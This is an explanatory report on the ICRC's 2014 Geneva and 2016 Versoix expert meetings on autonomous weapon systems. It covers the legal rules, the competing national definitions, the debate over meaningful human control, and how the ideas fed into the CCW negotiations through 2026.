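# The ICRC Expert Meetings on Autonomous Weapon Systems, 2014 and 2016

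## The two meetings, their reports and the definition they used

Under the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Navies and armies have had defensive guns and missiles of this kind since the 1980s, mostly to shoot down incoming projectiles. In the 2010s the spread of armed drones raised the possibility of mobile machines that would choose their own targets, including people, over a wide area. The ICRC held two expert meetings on the subject, in Geneva on 26–28 March 2014 and in nearby Versoix on 15–16 March 2016. At each, officials from about twenty states met engineers, military officers, lawyers and ethicists. The participants took no decisions, but the meetings led to reports, which the ICRC offered to governments as they began to discuss these weapons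 under a United Nations treaty.

### The law on attacks

The ICRC is a neutral and independent organisation, founded in 1863, that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. The Geneva Conventions originated in its work. They are part of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, which the ICRC promotes and helps to develop.

IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, but it restricts whom and what they may attack and how much harm they may cause to everyone else. Much of the detail is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the full report of the Geneva meeting, covers the rules that matter most for a weapon that selects targets.

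Under the rule of distinction, a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and in case of doubt an attacker must treat a person as a civilian. An attacker also may not target soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank nearly always meets these conditions, while a school meets them if troops are firing from its windows but may no longer meet them an hour after the troops leave.

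Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Civilians may die in a lawful attack, but not in numbers that are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. No formula exists for this comparison, so a commander has to make it case by case. The rule of precautions obliges the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians, to choose feasible ways of reducing the harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be indiscriminate or disproportionate.

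States also have to review the legality of a weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewers consider the weapon's design together with its normal or expected use, but they need not foresee every possible misuse. If they find the weapon lawful only in certain settings, those limits belong in its instructions and rules of engagement. In 2014 the ICRC identified at least nine states with a formal procedure for such reviews.

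The Martens Clause, a vaguer provision, has been part of the debate from the start. It first appeared in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899, and Additional Protocol I repeats it. Under the clause, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. The International Court of Justice called it an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology. Lawyers disagree about its effect. Some hold that a weapon can fail a legal review because it offends public conscience, even if no other rule forbids it. On this reading, an autonomous weapon could be unlawful even if it never hit a civilian. Others, among them the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, regard the clause as a fail-safe for gaps in treaty law, not a separate test. Speakers in Geneva were split between the same two views.

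Governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980. States use the treaty to prohibit or restrict particular weapons that are, in the words of its full title, "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects".

The ICRC first warned about autonomous weapons in 2011, in a report on international humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts, written for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. It called on states to consider the fundamental legal, ethical and societal issues before developing or deploying such weapons. According to the ICRC's 2014 background paper, the United States military went from around 50 unmanned aircraft in 2001 to around 8,000 in 2013. People still chose the targets and fired the weapons, but software already did much of the flying. In theory,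 letting the machine fire as well would be only one step further, though the background paper adds that this step would require a leap in technical capability. The judgements about schools and surrendering soldiers described above would then be left to the machine.

### Geneva and Versoix

Twenty-one states and 13 independent experts took part in the Geneva meeting, a broad three-day survey of the subject. The meeting began with civilian robotics, then covered the military reasons for wanting autonomy, weapons in use and in development, national policies, the rules on attacks, and accountability for violations, and ended with public conscience. The ICRC's stated aim was to understand the issues better and to let the participants share perspectives.

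The Versoix meeting was shorter and narrower. Twenty states and 14 individual experts attended. Sixteen of the states had also been in Geneva: Algeria, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Colombia, Kenya, Norway, Qatar and Saudi Arabia did not return, while Australia, Egypt, the Netherlands and Sweden were new. Participants spent most of the first day on weapons already in service, taking them one type at a time, from missile defences to torpedoes. The programme in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) shows that the organisers wanted to know how each type worked, against which targets, over what area and for how long, and why its users had placed limits on it. A participant in Geneva had asked for this kind of study. The ICRC's premise was that armed forces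 had used weapons with some autonomy for decades, and that their practice would be a better guide to where the limits should lie than speculation about future robots.

Both meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The annexes list every participant and scheduled speaker, while the summaries attribute the discussion to "one speaker", "a participant" or "several participants". The rule presumably made officials more willing to talk, but it also means that nobody can hold a government to a remark made in the room, and that it can be hard to tell how many participants held a view. The main exception to this anonymity is the 2014 session on national policy, where representatives of the United Kingdom and the United States presented policies their governments had already published.

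### Who answers for which text

The ICRC (2014) published its summary of the Geneva meeting on 9 May 2014, days before the first CCW meeting of experts on these weapons, which ran from 13 to 16 May. An ICRC notice from that week announced that Kathleen Lawand, the head of its arms unit, would present the highlights at the opening session. The full report followed in November. (The ICRC's 2016 report twice dates that first CCW meeting to April 2014, although the 2014 report correctly gives May.) After Versoix, the ICRC first published a paper of its own, *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), dated 11 April 2016, the day the third CCW meeting opened. The full report of the Versoix meeting appeared in August.

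The two full reports have the same three parts, which differ in authority. Part I is the ICRC's summary of the presentations and discussions. The ICRC takes sole responsibility for it, and no state approved the text. In the 2014 summary, the ICRC cautions that the key points "do not necessarily reflect a convergence of views", and that any mention of agreement gives only a sense of the views of those who spoke.

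Part II of each report contains summaries that speakers wrote and signed on their own responsibility, eight in 2014 and thirteen in 2016. Elsewhere, the reports do not name who made an argument. The 2014 summaries were all by independent experts, while the 2016 contributors included people from the Chinese and British defence ministries and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The signed summaries are not statements of government policy, and some contain material that the speaker did not present at the meeting.

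Part III is an edited version of the background paper that ICRC staff circulated before each meeting. It is the most thorough part of each report and probably the easiest to misquote, because it reads like an official position but, the ICRC states, does not necessarily represent one. In the 2014 report, its section on technology relies mainly on American and British sources because those governments had published the most. The "Views" paper is the text to cite for what the ICRC itself thought in 2016.

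### The working definition

For the Geneva meeting, the ICRC defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can "independently select and attack targets", that is, weapons with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself falls outside this definition if a person selects the target and fires.

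The ICRC's 2016 wording is fuller. It defines an autonomous weapon system as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". Such a system selects and attacks targets "without human intervention". To select means to "search for or detect, identify, track, select", and to attack means to "use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy". After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors and software carry out the targeting that a human operator would ordinarily control directly.

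Neither version mentions intelligence, learning or adaptability. In its 2011 report, the ICRC had distinguished automated weapons, which could detect a particular type of target and fire on it by themselves, from autonomous ones, which could learn or adapt their functioning to changing circumstances. It said a "truly autonomous" weapon would need artificial intelligence capable of implementing IHL. By 2014 the ICRC was using one term for both categories. At Versoix it explained that it had based the definition on the role of the human rather than the "degree of autonomy", because every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself raises the same questions, however simple its software. Those questions are whether the weapon can attack in a way that respects IHL, whether anyone can be held to account if something goes wrong, and whether it is ethically acceptable for it to select and attack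 targets at all.

There was also a technical argument for the change. All three speakers in the opening session at Versoix agreed that no clear line separates "automated" from "autonomous" weapons. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency makes the same point in his signed summary in the ICRC's report. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can handle unexpected events without an operator, but by "unexpected" they mean only events not foreseen in detail. An autopilot can handle a gust because its designers included gusts in their model of the environment. By this definition, the aerial torpedoes of the First World War were completely autonomous after launch. Hagström also thinks that words such as "decision" and "learning" are misleading when applied to machines.

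### The American and British definitions

In 2014 only the United States and the United Kingdom were known to have a national policy on autonomous weapon systems, and they defined such systems very differently.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", commonly described as having the human "out of the loop". A human-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can stop it (the human is "on the loop"). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected ("in the loop"). A new weapon's class determines how much scrutiny it gets. A speaker in Geneva explained that the policy accepted semi-autonomous weapons for lethal use in attack and defence,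 and supervised ones for local defence against vehicles and materiel. Lethal weapons outside those limits needed special approval before development and again before fielding.

British doctrine defined autonomy much more strictly. It classed a system that follows "a pre-defined set of rules with predictable outcomes" as automated. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", perceive its environment and choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight.

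The choice of definition determines how the Phalanx, a 20 mm gun that defends warships, is classified. Once a sailor has activated it, it detects incoming missiles by radar, tracks them and fires, while a human supervises and may be able to deactivate it. Under the ICRC's definition it is an autonomous weapon system, and under the American directive it is a supervised autonomous one. Under the British definition it is automated, because it follows rules that people wrote in advance. Britain had declared that it would not permit the "autonomous release of weapons", but under its definition this promise ruled out only machines that nobody had yet built, not the Phalanx. The British speakers said that humans control existing automated weapons by setting their parameters beforehand.

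The ICRC and the Americans agree about the Phalanx but can differ on artillery shells that, after firing, search a designated area with their own sensors and strike what matches a target type. The directive can treat such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous because a person has already selected the target group and aimed accordingly. The ICRC counts them among the weapons with some autonomy in their critical functions because the shell determines which vehicle it hits. The two definitions look nearly identical but differ on whether choosing an area and a type of target counts as selecting the target.

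Supervision is another weak point. The ICRC's 2014 background paper sets Human Rights Watch's definitions beside the American ones. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. That is a reasonable concern when a weapon is defending a ship against a missile, because the supervisor may have only seconds to intervene.

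### The dispute over breadth

Some participants at Versoix thought the ICRC's definition was too broad, particularly as a basis for regulation, because it includes weapons that states already regard as lawful. One said states would need a narrower definition to agree on rules. Another wanted to judge autonomy at the level of the complete weapon system, so that autonomy in one function would not be enough to classify it as an autonomous weapon.

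A participant who supported the ICRC replied that a broad definition lets people study existing weapons and find out which features of their use keep them within the law. The ICRC gives the same reason in its "Views" paper. It had also told the meeting that it was not using the definition to develop new norms or establish a prohibition.

That answer seems right but incomplete. A definition limited to future, "fully autonomous" machines would have left the Versoix meeting with nothing to examine, and one participant doubted that such machines would ever exist. But the answer mostly postpones the objection. No state with missile defences will sign a ban that covers them, so anyone who wants a treaty has to write a second, narrower definition within the ICRC's category. One speaker in the closing session proposed that governments stop trying to define autonomous weapon systems and talk about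 autonomy in the critical functions instead.

The American categories have changed little since. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced the 2012 directive in January 2023, but Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. A larger revision may follow. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews thereafter. CSIS proposes extending the definition to the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Britain did not keep its high threshold for calling a system autonomous. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee found that the government had no operational definition of autonomous weapons and urged it to adopt one.

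There is no international definition either, as the Congressional Research Service confirmed in March 2026. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz, now out of government, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous. Participants at Versoix had already debated whether autonomy was a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree. The ICRC's definition treats it as a yes-or-no property, and puts a ship's gun in the same class as a weapon that roams in search of people to attack. The legal difference between them lies in the task, the target and the surroundings in which a commander uses them.

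## What would make human control meaningful

Someone always decides to switch an autonomous weapon on, and usually also decides where it will operate and what kind of object it may strike. Critics doubt that these decisions are enough to keep the use of force under human control. They call for "meaningful human control", a phrase less than a year old when the ICRC held its first meeting.

### The origin of the phrase

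The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews. In March 2012 the group called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, made the ban part of a broader demand that international law require such control over every individual attack.

The British government had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The note said this would be legal if the control system properly assessed the rules on attacks. The campaigners replied that the government's promise needed a definition of control. They accepted that a person would always set some parameters of a mission, but did not think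 this was enough. They wanted the people responsible to have adequate information about the target area, why an object had been suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. They also wanted to require a human operator to take a positive action to start the attack, and to have those who assessed the information and carried out the attack answer for the outcome.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for CCW delegates that November, gave an example of control that is not meaningful: a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information.

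At the Geneva meeting four months later, speakers and participants recognised the importance of keeping human control over selecting and attacking targets. According to the ICRC's summary, they were less clear about what would make that control meaningful. Several participants complained about the lack of clarity in the session on national policy, and a speaker on ethics wanted a legal norm that would require meaningful control and define it. The 2016 Versoix meeting had a separate session on the subject, and the ICRC's background paper listed elements of meaningful control. The most developed argument is in the summary that Richard Moyes of Article 36 signed for the ICRC's 2016 report.

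### Moyes's argument

Moyes starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply violent force without any human control. The second is that a human who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not control the machine in any substantive sense. He concludes that some human control is necessary and that it has to be substantial, and he uses the word "meaningful" for that threshold.

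Critics said that "meaningful" was vague. Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments agree on what the control consists of. That is true, but it also means that agreeing on the phrase settles very little. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in 2014 that people were using the phrase without saying whether the human should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Article 36 itself conceded in an April 2016 briefing paper that nobody had yet defined the phrase.

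One participant at Versoix wanted to drop the word "meaningful", arguing that control over a weapon is either present or absent. But the requirement would be nearly worthless if the man with the fire button counted as being in control. If he doesn't count, control has to include more than the power to fire, such as knowledge of the target, and dropping the word doesn't settle how much more.

Moyes notes that the legal rules on attacks address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. In his view, machines do not apply legal rules, even when their programs resemble those rules. A munition that homes in on the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process, and a commander must anticipate the results when judging whether the attack is lawful.

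The law also requires these judgements for each attack. The attacker must direct it at a specific military objective, weigh the civilian harm against the advantage expected from that attack, and be able to cancel it. Moyes infers that a machine may not set its own military objective, and may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement and some means of acting on it in time. Programming the judgement in advance would not satisfy the law, which requires people to judge case by case. On this argument, even a weapon that told soldiers from civilians better than any human could not lawfully move on to new attacks by itself.

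Much now depends on what counts as "an attack". Moyes accepts that an attack can include several strikes on several objects, but thinks it must have some boundary in space, time or concept. He worries that autonomous weapons would stretch that boundary. Suppose an army treated a week-long hunt for tanks across a province as one attack. A commander could approve the whole hunt because its expected results were acceptable overall, even though some of the strikes would have been unlawful if judged separately. Moyes thinks that national legal reviews could not prevent this, because reviewers would be applying the same legal tests that the weapon was weakening.

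This is the weakest part of the argument, because the law does not fix the size of an attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which leaves open how much violence makes up one attack. Moyes concedes this gap. He writes that a strike on a group of fighting vehicles may be reasonable if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows, but that if they are spread over ever more ground, her understanding becomes too limited for a legal assessment at some point that existing law does not specify.

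The same difficulty came up at Versoix, where one participant asked whether the commander must assess legality when she activates the weapon or before each attack. A speaker answered that every use of force must comply with the law, but that armed forces assess the legality of pre-planned attacks at the planning stage. The ICRC recorded that it remained unclear whether activating the weapon is itself an attack or whether the attack occurs only when the weapon uses force. If activation is the attack, one judgement might cover everything the weapon does afterwards, but if each strike is an attack, the commander may have to judge strikes she cannot foresee. Moyes's rule against moving from one attack to the next therefore needs an agreed definition of an attack, and he wanted states to supply one by specifying the control they require.

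### The elements of control

Moyes groups the elements of control under four headings:

- **Technology.** It should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works.
- **Information.** The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
- **Judgement and action.** A human has to judge and act in good time, and be able to intervene later.
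- **Accountability.** It should extend beyond the commander to the people who produce the weapon and the information.

The ICRC's background paper, which drew on the campaigners' earlier work, lists five elements of meaningful human control: predictability (knowledge of how the weapon will function in a given context); reliability (knowledge of how often it will function as intended); human intervention during development, deployment and use; accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings; and accountability afterwards. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then writing for an American think tank, had proposed a shorter list in 2015. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman quotes it in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) as informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of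 trained operators.

The lists have most points in common, but they do not specify how much of each element is enough. Moyes admits that each would need its own "tests of sufficiency". He comes closest to a measure when he argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates by itself over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, and people have less control over it.

Suppose that one weapon searches for armoured vehicles within 2 km of a point for 10 minutes, and another searches within 20 km for four hours. (These figures are illustrative and come from neither ICRC report.) The first weapon searches about 12.6 square kilometres and the second about 1,257, so the first covers a hundredth of the area for a twenty-fourth of the time.

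Before launching the ten-minute weapon, the commander could use drone footage of the whole circle to count the vehicles and look for civilians near them. The picture would still be fairly accurate when the weapon shut down, because a person on foot covers only about 800 metres in ten minutes. She would have to watch the roads, though, since a car at 60 km/h could arrive from 10 km away.

With the four-hour weapon, she would rely on maps, older intelligence and general expectations about traffic. Someone could walk from the centre of the circle to its edge before the weapon stopped. She would know what type of object it was looking for, but probably not which one it would hit or who would be nearby. It might also hit the wrong type of object. Article 36 warned in its 2013 memo that a munition that looks for engine heat might mistake a tractor, a lorry or a school bus for a fighting vehicle.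 Her own intentions could also change in that time, for instance if her side agreed to a ceasefire.

The ratios do not measure control itself. Moyes notes that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land. He also wants a clear way to intervene with any weapon that operates for a long time. A working radio link to the four-hour weapon would restore some of the control the commander had lost. Without one, all her control would come from decisions she made before the launch.

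### Control before launch and control during the attack

The ICRC divides the life of a weapon into three stages. During development, people design, program and test it, and lawyers review it. During deployment, a commander decides to use it for a particular purpose and situation, which takes training and information about the area, including whether civilians are there. During operation, the weapon selects and attacks its targets. People clearly exert control in development and deployment. The ICRC left open whether this can make up for little or no control during operation. It thought the answer would depend on the weapon's predictability and reliability and on the conditions its users set: the task, the type of target and force, the environment, the area, the duration and the level of supervision.

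Merel Ekelhof, a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, gave the most favourable answer at Versoix. She objected to the usual talk of humans in, on or out of "the loop", because it is often unclear what the loop is. She proposed treating it as the whole process by which armed forces choose and strike targets. NATO divides this into six phases. A commander sets the objectives, and staff develop and validate targets, which includes checking them against the law. They analyse the available means and match them to the targets. The assigned unit then plans the mission in detail and carries it out, and the force assesses the results.

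An autonomous weapon acts by itself only in the fifth phase, when the unit uses force. Ekelhof's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches a predefined area for hostile radar signals and attacks their source. Nobody can intervene in its choice of target after activation. But by then people have set the goals, gathered the intelligence, chosen the weapon and limited where and when it operates, so in her view the process as a whole is still largely under human control.

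Ekelhof's account usefully corrects the idea that control exists only at the trigger, but it does not fully answer Moyes's point. Staff who validate a particular bridge judge the object that the weapon will hit, whereas staff who send a Harpy to search an area may have judged only a class of radar. The difference hardly matters in a small area with known radars, but it grows with the size of the area and the length of the search. Her account explains where armed forces exercise control, but not when they have too little. She did warn that people should take the possibility of a machine-dominated targeting process seriously, however remote it seemed.

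Suchman was more sceptical about control by design. In her paper for the CCW meeting in April 2016, she argued that military rules always need interpretation in the situation at hand, whereas a programmer must specify in advance the conditions under which a machine will act. The law gives no definition of a civilian that anyone could translate into a recognition algorithm. If she is right, careful programming cannot replace a person's judgement on the spot, at least when the targets are people. She expressly excluded from her argument defensive weapons that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming device.

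The computer scientist Noel Sharkey had already proposed a way of grading control during operation at the Geneva meeting. Instead of ranking weapons by autonomy, he ranked them by what the human supervisor does. His signed summary in the ICRC's 2014 report gives a verdict on each level:

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Acceptable, with adequate attention to the conditions in which the human decides |
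| 2 | The program offers a list of targets and a human chooses from it | Acceptable on the same condition |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human has to approve it | Possibly acceptable, with enough time to deliberate |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable risk of mishap |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable risk of mishap |

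The important difference is between levels 3 and 4. If a distracted operator does nothing, the attack doesn't happen at level 3 but goes ahead at level 4. A participant in Geneva doubted that supervision means much when the time to intervene is extremely short. For someone with two seconds to stop a missile launch, level 4 is hardly different from level 5. Approval at level 3 can also become a formality. Another speaker in Geneva mentioned "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, which could turn the operator into the man with the fire button.

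Sharkey did not apply his scale strictly. In a footnote he allowed that the automatic guns that defend ships and bases against incoming munitions may be acceptable, although their operators typically have only a short time to stop them. He reasoned that these weapons repeat a small set of defined actions from a fixed base, in uncluttered surroundings with little risk to civilians, under constant human monitoring. So even for Sharkey, tight limits on the task and the surroundings could compensate for a short veto period, which is close to Ekelhof's view of present weapons.

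### American and British wording

The US directive of 2012 required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force, but did not mention meaningful human control. A speaker in Geneva explained that the policy did not define "appropriate", and that the right level might differ with the weapon, the environment and the type of force. The choice of "judgment" over "control" also matters, because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon that she can't steer or recall afterwards. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the US government said that the requirement meant broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

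The 2023 version of the directive kept the phrase, but the president ordered an update in June 2026, so its wording could change. That wording matters more now that the Pentagon reportedly intends to create a twelfth combatant command, the highest level of its operational structure, for autonomous warfare (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

Britain gave a stronger-sounding assurance in 2013 and 2014, when its representatives said that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". But for weapons with an automatic mode, this meant that a person always sets the mode's parameters, as a minister told the House of Commons in June 2013, according to the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Article 36 had called this kind of control insufficient two months earlier.

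At Versoix, Lieutenant Colonel John Stroud-Turp of the Ministry of Defence wrote that Britain did not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in its policy or doctrine. He described British practice in more demanding terms, saying that a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons. That description fits a remotely piloted drone well but is harder to apply to a ship's gun in automatic mode, unless switching the gun on counts as assessing every missile it later shoots down.

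The British government changed its wording in its 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. Campaigners quoted in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the recognition that there is a limit but complained that the policy lacked detail. The new phrase brings Britain closer to the United States. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", and "context-appropriate" lets the government decide how much human involvement each weapon needs.

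### Later refinements

Researchers have since tried to turn the elements into practical measures. In 2020 a joint study by the Stockholm institute SIPRI and the ICRC distinguished limits on the weapon's use (such as its targets, area and duration), control over the surroundings (such as barriers or warnings that keep civilians away) and arrangements for people to supervise the weapon and intervene. This suggests a partial answer to the ICRC's question about the three stages. A force that cannot intervene during operation can compensate by using the weapon in a smaller area, for a shorter time or where there are fewer civilians, though the study gave no formula for how much compensation is needed.

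*Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article in the ICRC's journal, supports a binding obligation to retain meaningful human control. It explains that the obligation would be difficult to write into law because it needs new diplomatic language and because the military value of autonomy is hard to give up.

The American debate of 2026 has exposed a further problem, which is that the Pentagon's existing definitions depend mainly on who selects the target. If software finds and ranks the targets and an officer approves each one, the weapon that strikes them may not count as autonomous, even if the officer knows little more than what the screen shows. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating these definitions as the Pentagon puts AI into weapons. The CSIS proposal to extend the definition to the whole kill chain would also cover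 the finding and ranking of targets.

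## What the CCW talks took from the meetings

The ICRC can address CCW meetings and circulate papers, but only the states that have joined the treaty (128 in 2026) take decisions. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. An idea from the expert meetings in Geneva or Versoix could enter an agreed text only if at least one government wanted it included and none blocked it.

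### From the first CCW meeting to a formal group

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement to the first CCW meeting on 13 May 2014, began with highlights from the ICRC's expert meeting in Geneva and ended with six questions for governments. How broad should the discussions be? What is meaningful human control, and is the same amount necessary everywhere? What can governments learn from weapons already in service? How could a weapon comply with the law as it became less predictable? Is autonomy necessary if people could do the same task by remote control? Would such weapons be ethically acceptable? The ICRC did not propose a ban, but it reported that some people at its meeting wanted one, while others thought existing law was sufficient.

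*Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes meaningful human control as the main common ground at that first CCW meeting. According to the chair's report, many delegations found the notion useful and others thought it needed more study. A ban was one of four options. A few delegates argued that autonomous weapons could comply with international law and might have advantages over human soldiers, and that national legal reviews would be enough.

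At Versoix, the ICRC took up the question it had raised about existing weapons, and it brought the results to the third CCW meeting in April 2016. Its "Views" paper described three approaches. States could strengthen their national legal reviews. They could define the weapons that cause legal or ethical problems and set limits on those. Or they could work out how much human control the law and ethics require, and base the limits on that. The ICRC preferred to start from human control while also improving legal reviews, and thought that starting from a definition might lead to the same result.

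In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), a statement read on the same day, the ICRC urged governments to decide the direction of future work at the treaty's Review Conference that December, and to focus on where the limits on autonomy should lie.

The Review Conference, which the parties hold about every five years, instead created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) with a much looser task, which was to explore and agree on possible recommendations on options, without any commitment to limits. The group first met in November 2017. One speaker at Versoix had proposed that governments stop trying to define autonomous weapons and discuss autonomy in the critical functions. The GGE still argued about a definition for years, but the one it reached depends on functions.

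### The Guiding Principles

The ICRC kept submitting material to the new group. In June 2018 it held a round table with specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence, and in 2019 it gave the GGE a report of the discussion. The specialists' main worry was machine learning, because even the engineers who build such a system may be unable to predict or explain its output. In November 2018 the ICRC also submitted a paper on human control to the annual meeting of CCW states. In it, human control had three components: supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon; predictable and reliable technology; and operational constraints on the task, the type of target, the environment, the time-frame and the area of movement. The operational constraints come almost unchanged from the 2016 "Views" paper.

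The GGE agreed on ten principles in 2018 and added another in 2019, and the CCW states endorsed all eleven that November. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command, and must check the legality of new weapons. They should also protect the weapons against hacking, theft and proliferation, and assess risks as part of the design. Governments should consider how the technology might help them uphold the law, avoid describing machines as if they were people, and avoid hampering civilian technology. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate forum for the issue.

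The principle added in 2019 concerns "human-machine interaction", which "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle" of a weapon. In 2016 the ICRC had written that human control "can take various forms and operate at different stages of the 'life cycle'". The similarity is probably not a coincidence, although the phrase could have reached the drafters through another paper. But the ICRC wrote about control, while the governments agreed only on interaction, which a state can have with its weapons without much control over them. None of the principles mentions meaningful human control.

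### The ICRC's recommendations of 2021

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules, although it had said at Versoix that this was not its aim. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and those "designed or used to apply force against persons". For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended a combination of limits. The table lists each limit beside the constraints the ICRC described in its 2014 highlights and 2016 paper.

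| Limit recommended in 2021 | 2014 highlights | 2016 "Views" paper |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target, such as only objects that are military objectives by nature | Types of target | Type of target |
| Duration, geographical scope and scale of use, including to enable human judgement and control over a specific attack | Context of use | Time-frame; movement in space |
| Situations of use, such as only those without civilians or civilian objects | Context of use | Environment |
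| Human–machine interaction, notably for effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation | Not in the list | Human supervision and ability to deactivate |

In 2014 and 2016 these were mostly observations about how armed forces kept existing weapons under control. In 2021 the ICRC recommended making them rules for every autonomous weapon. The task came first in both earlier lists, but the 2021 recommendations contain no separate limit on it, perhaps because limits on the target and the situation already restrict most of what it would. Reliability and adaptability, also on the 2016 list, mainly affect whether anyone can predict a weapon's effects, so they belong with the first prohibition.

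The ban on targeting people had less basis in the earlier work. In Geneva some speakers had argued that the decision to take a life must remain with humans even when the target is lawful. In 2016 the ICRC only asked what ethical considerations would arise if a weapon used force against a person autonomously. It answered more fully in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), where it found it difficult to envisage a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It added that police forces, armed groups and criminals might also acquire such weapons.

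The same paper explains why the ICRC would allow only objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, so a weapon given the bus as a target in the morning might strike it in the afternoon, when it is carrying schoolchildren.

### What is in the negotiating text

The CCW states did not take up the 2021 recommendations at their Review Conference that December. In 2023 they gave the GGE the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, did this through a draft that he revised after each round of talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the draft as recording provisional rough consensus. By late 2025, 39 of the treaty's parties considered it developed enough for negotiations,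 according to the ICRC (2025). A United Nations transcript records the chair later telling a preparatory meeting that the GGE had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This is recognisably the ICRC's category of 2014 and 2016, and it doesn't require intelligence or learning. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) uses nearly the same wording, except that its weapons "select and apply force to" targets.

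The word "identify" was removed from the draft and later restored. Reaching Critical Will recorded in January 2026 that some delegations feared the word would narrow the category of autonomous weapons, so the chair added that a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The ICRC had treated identifying a target as part of selecting it.

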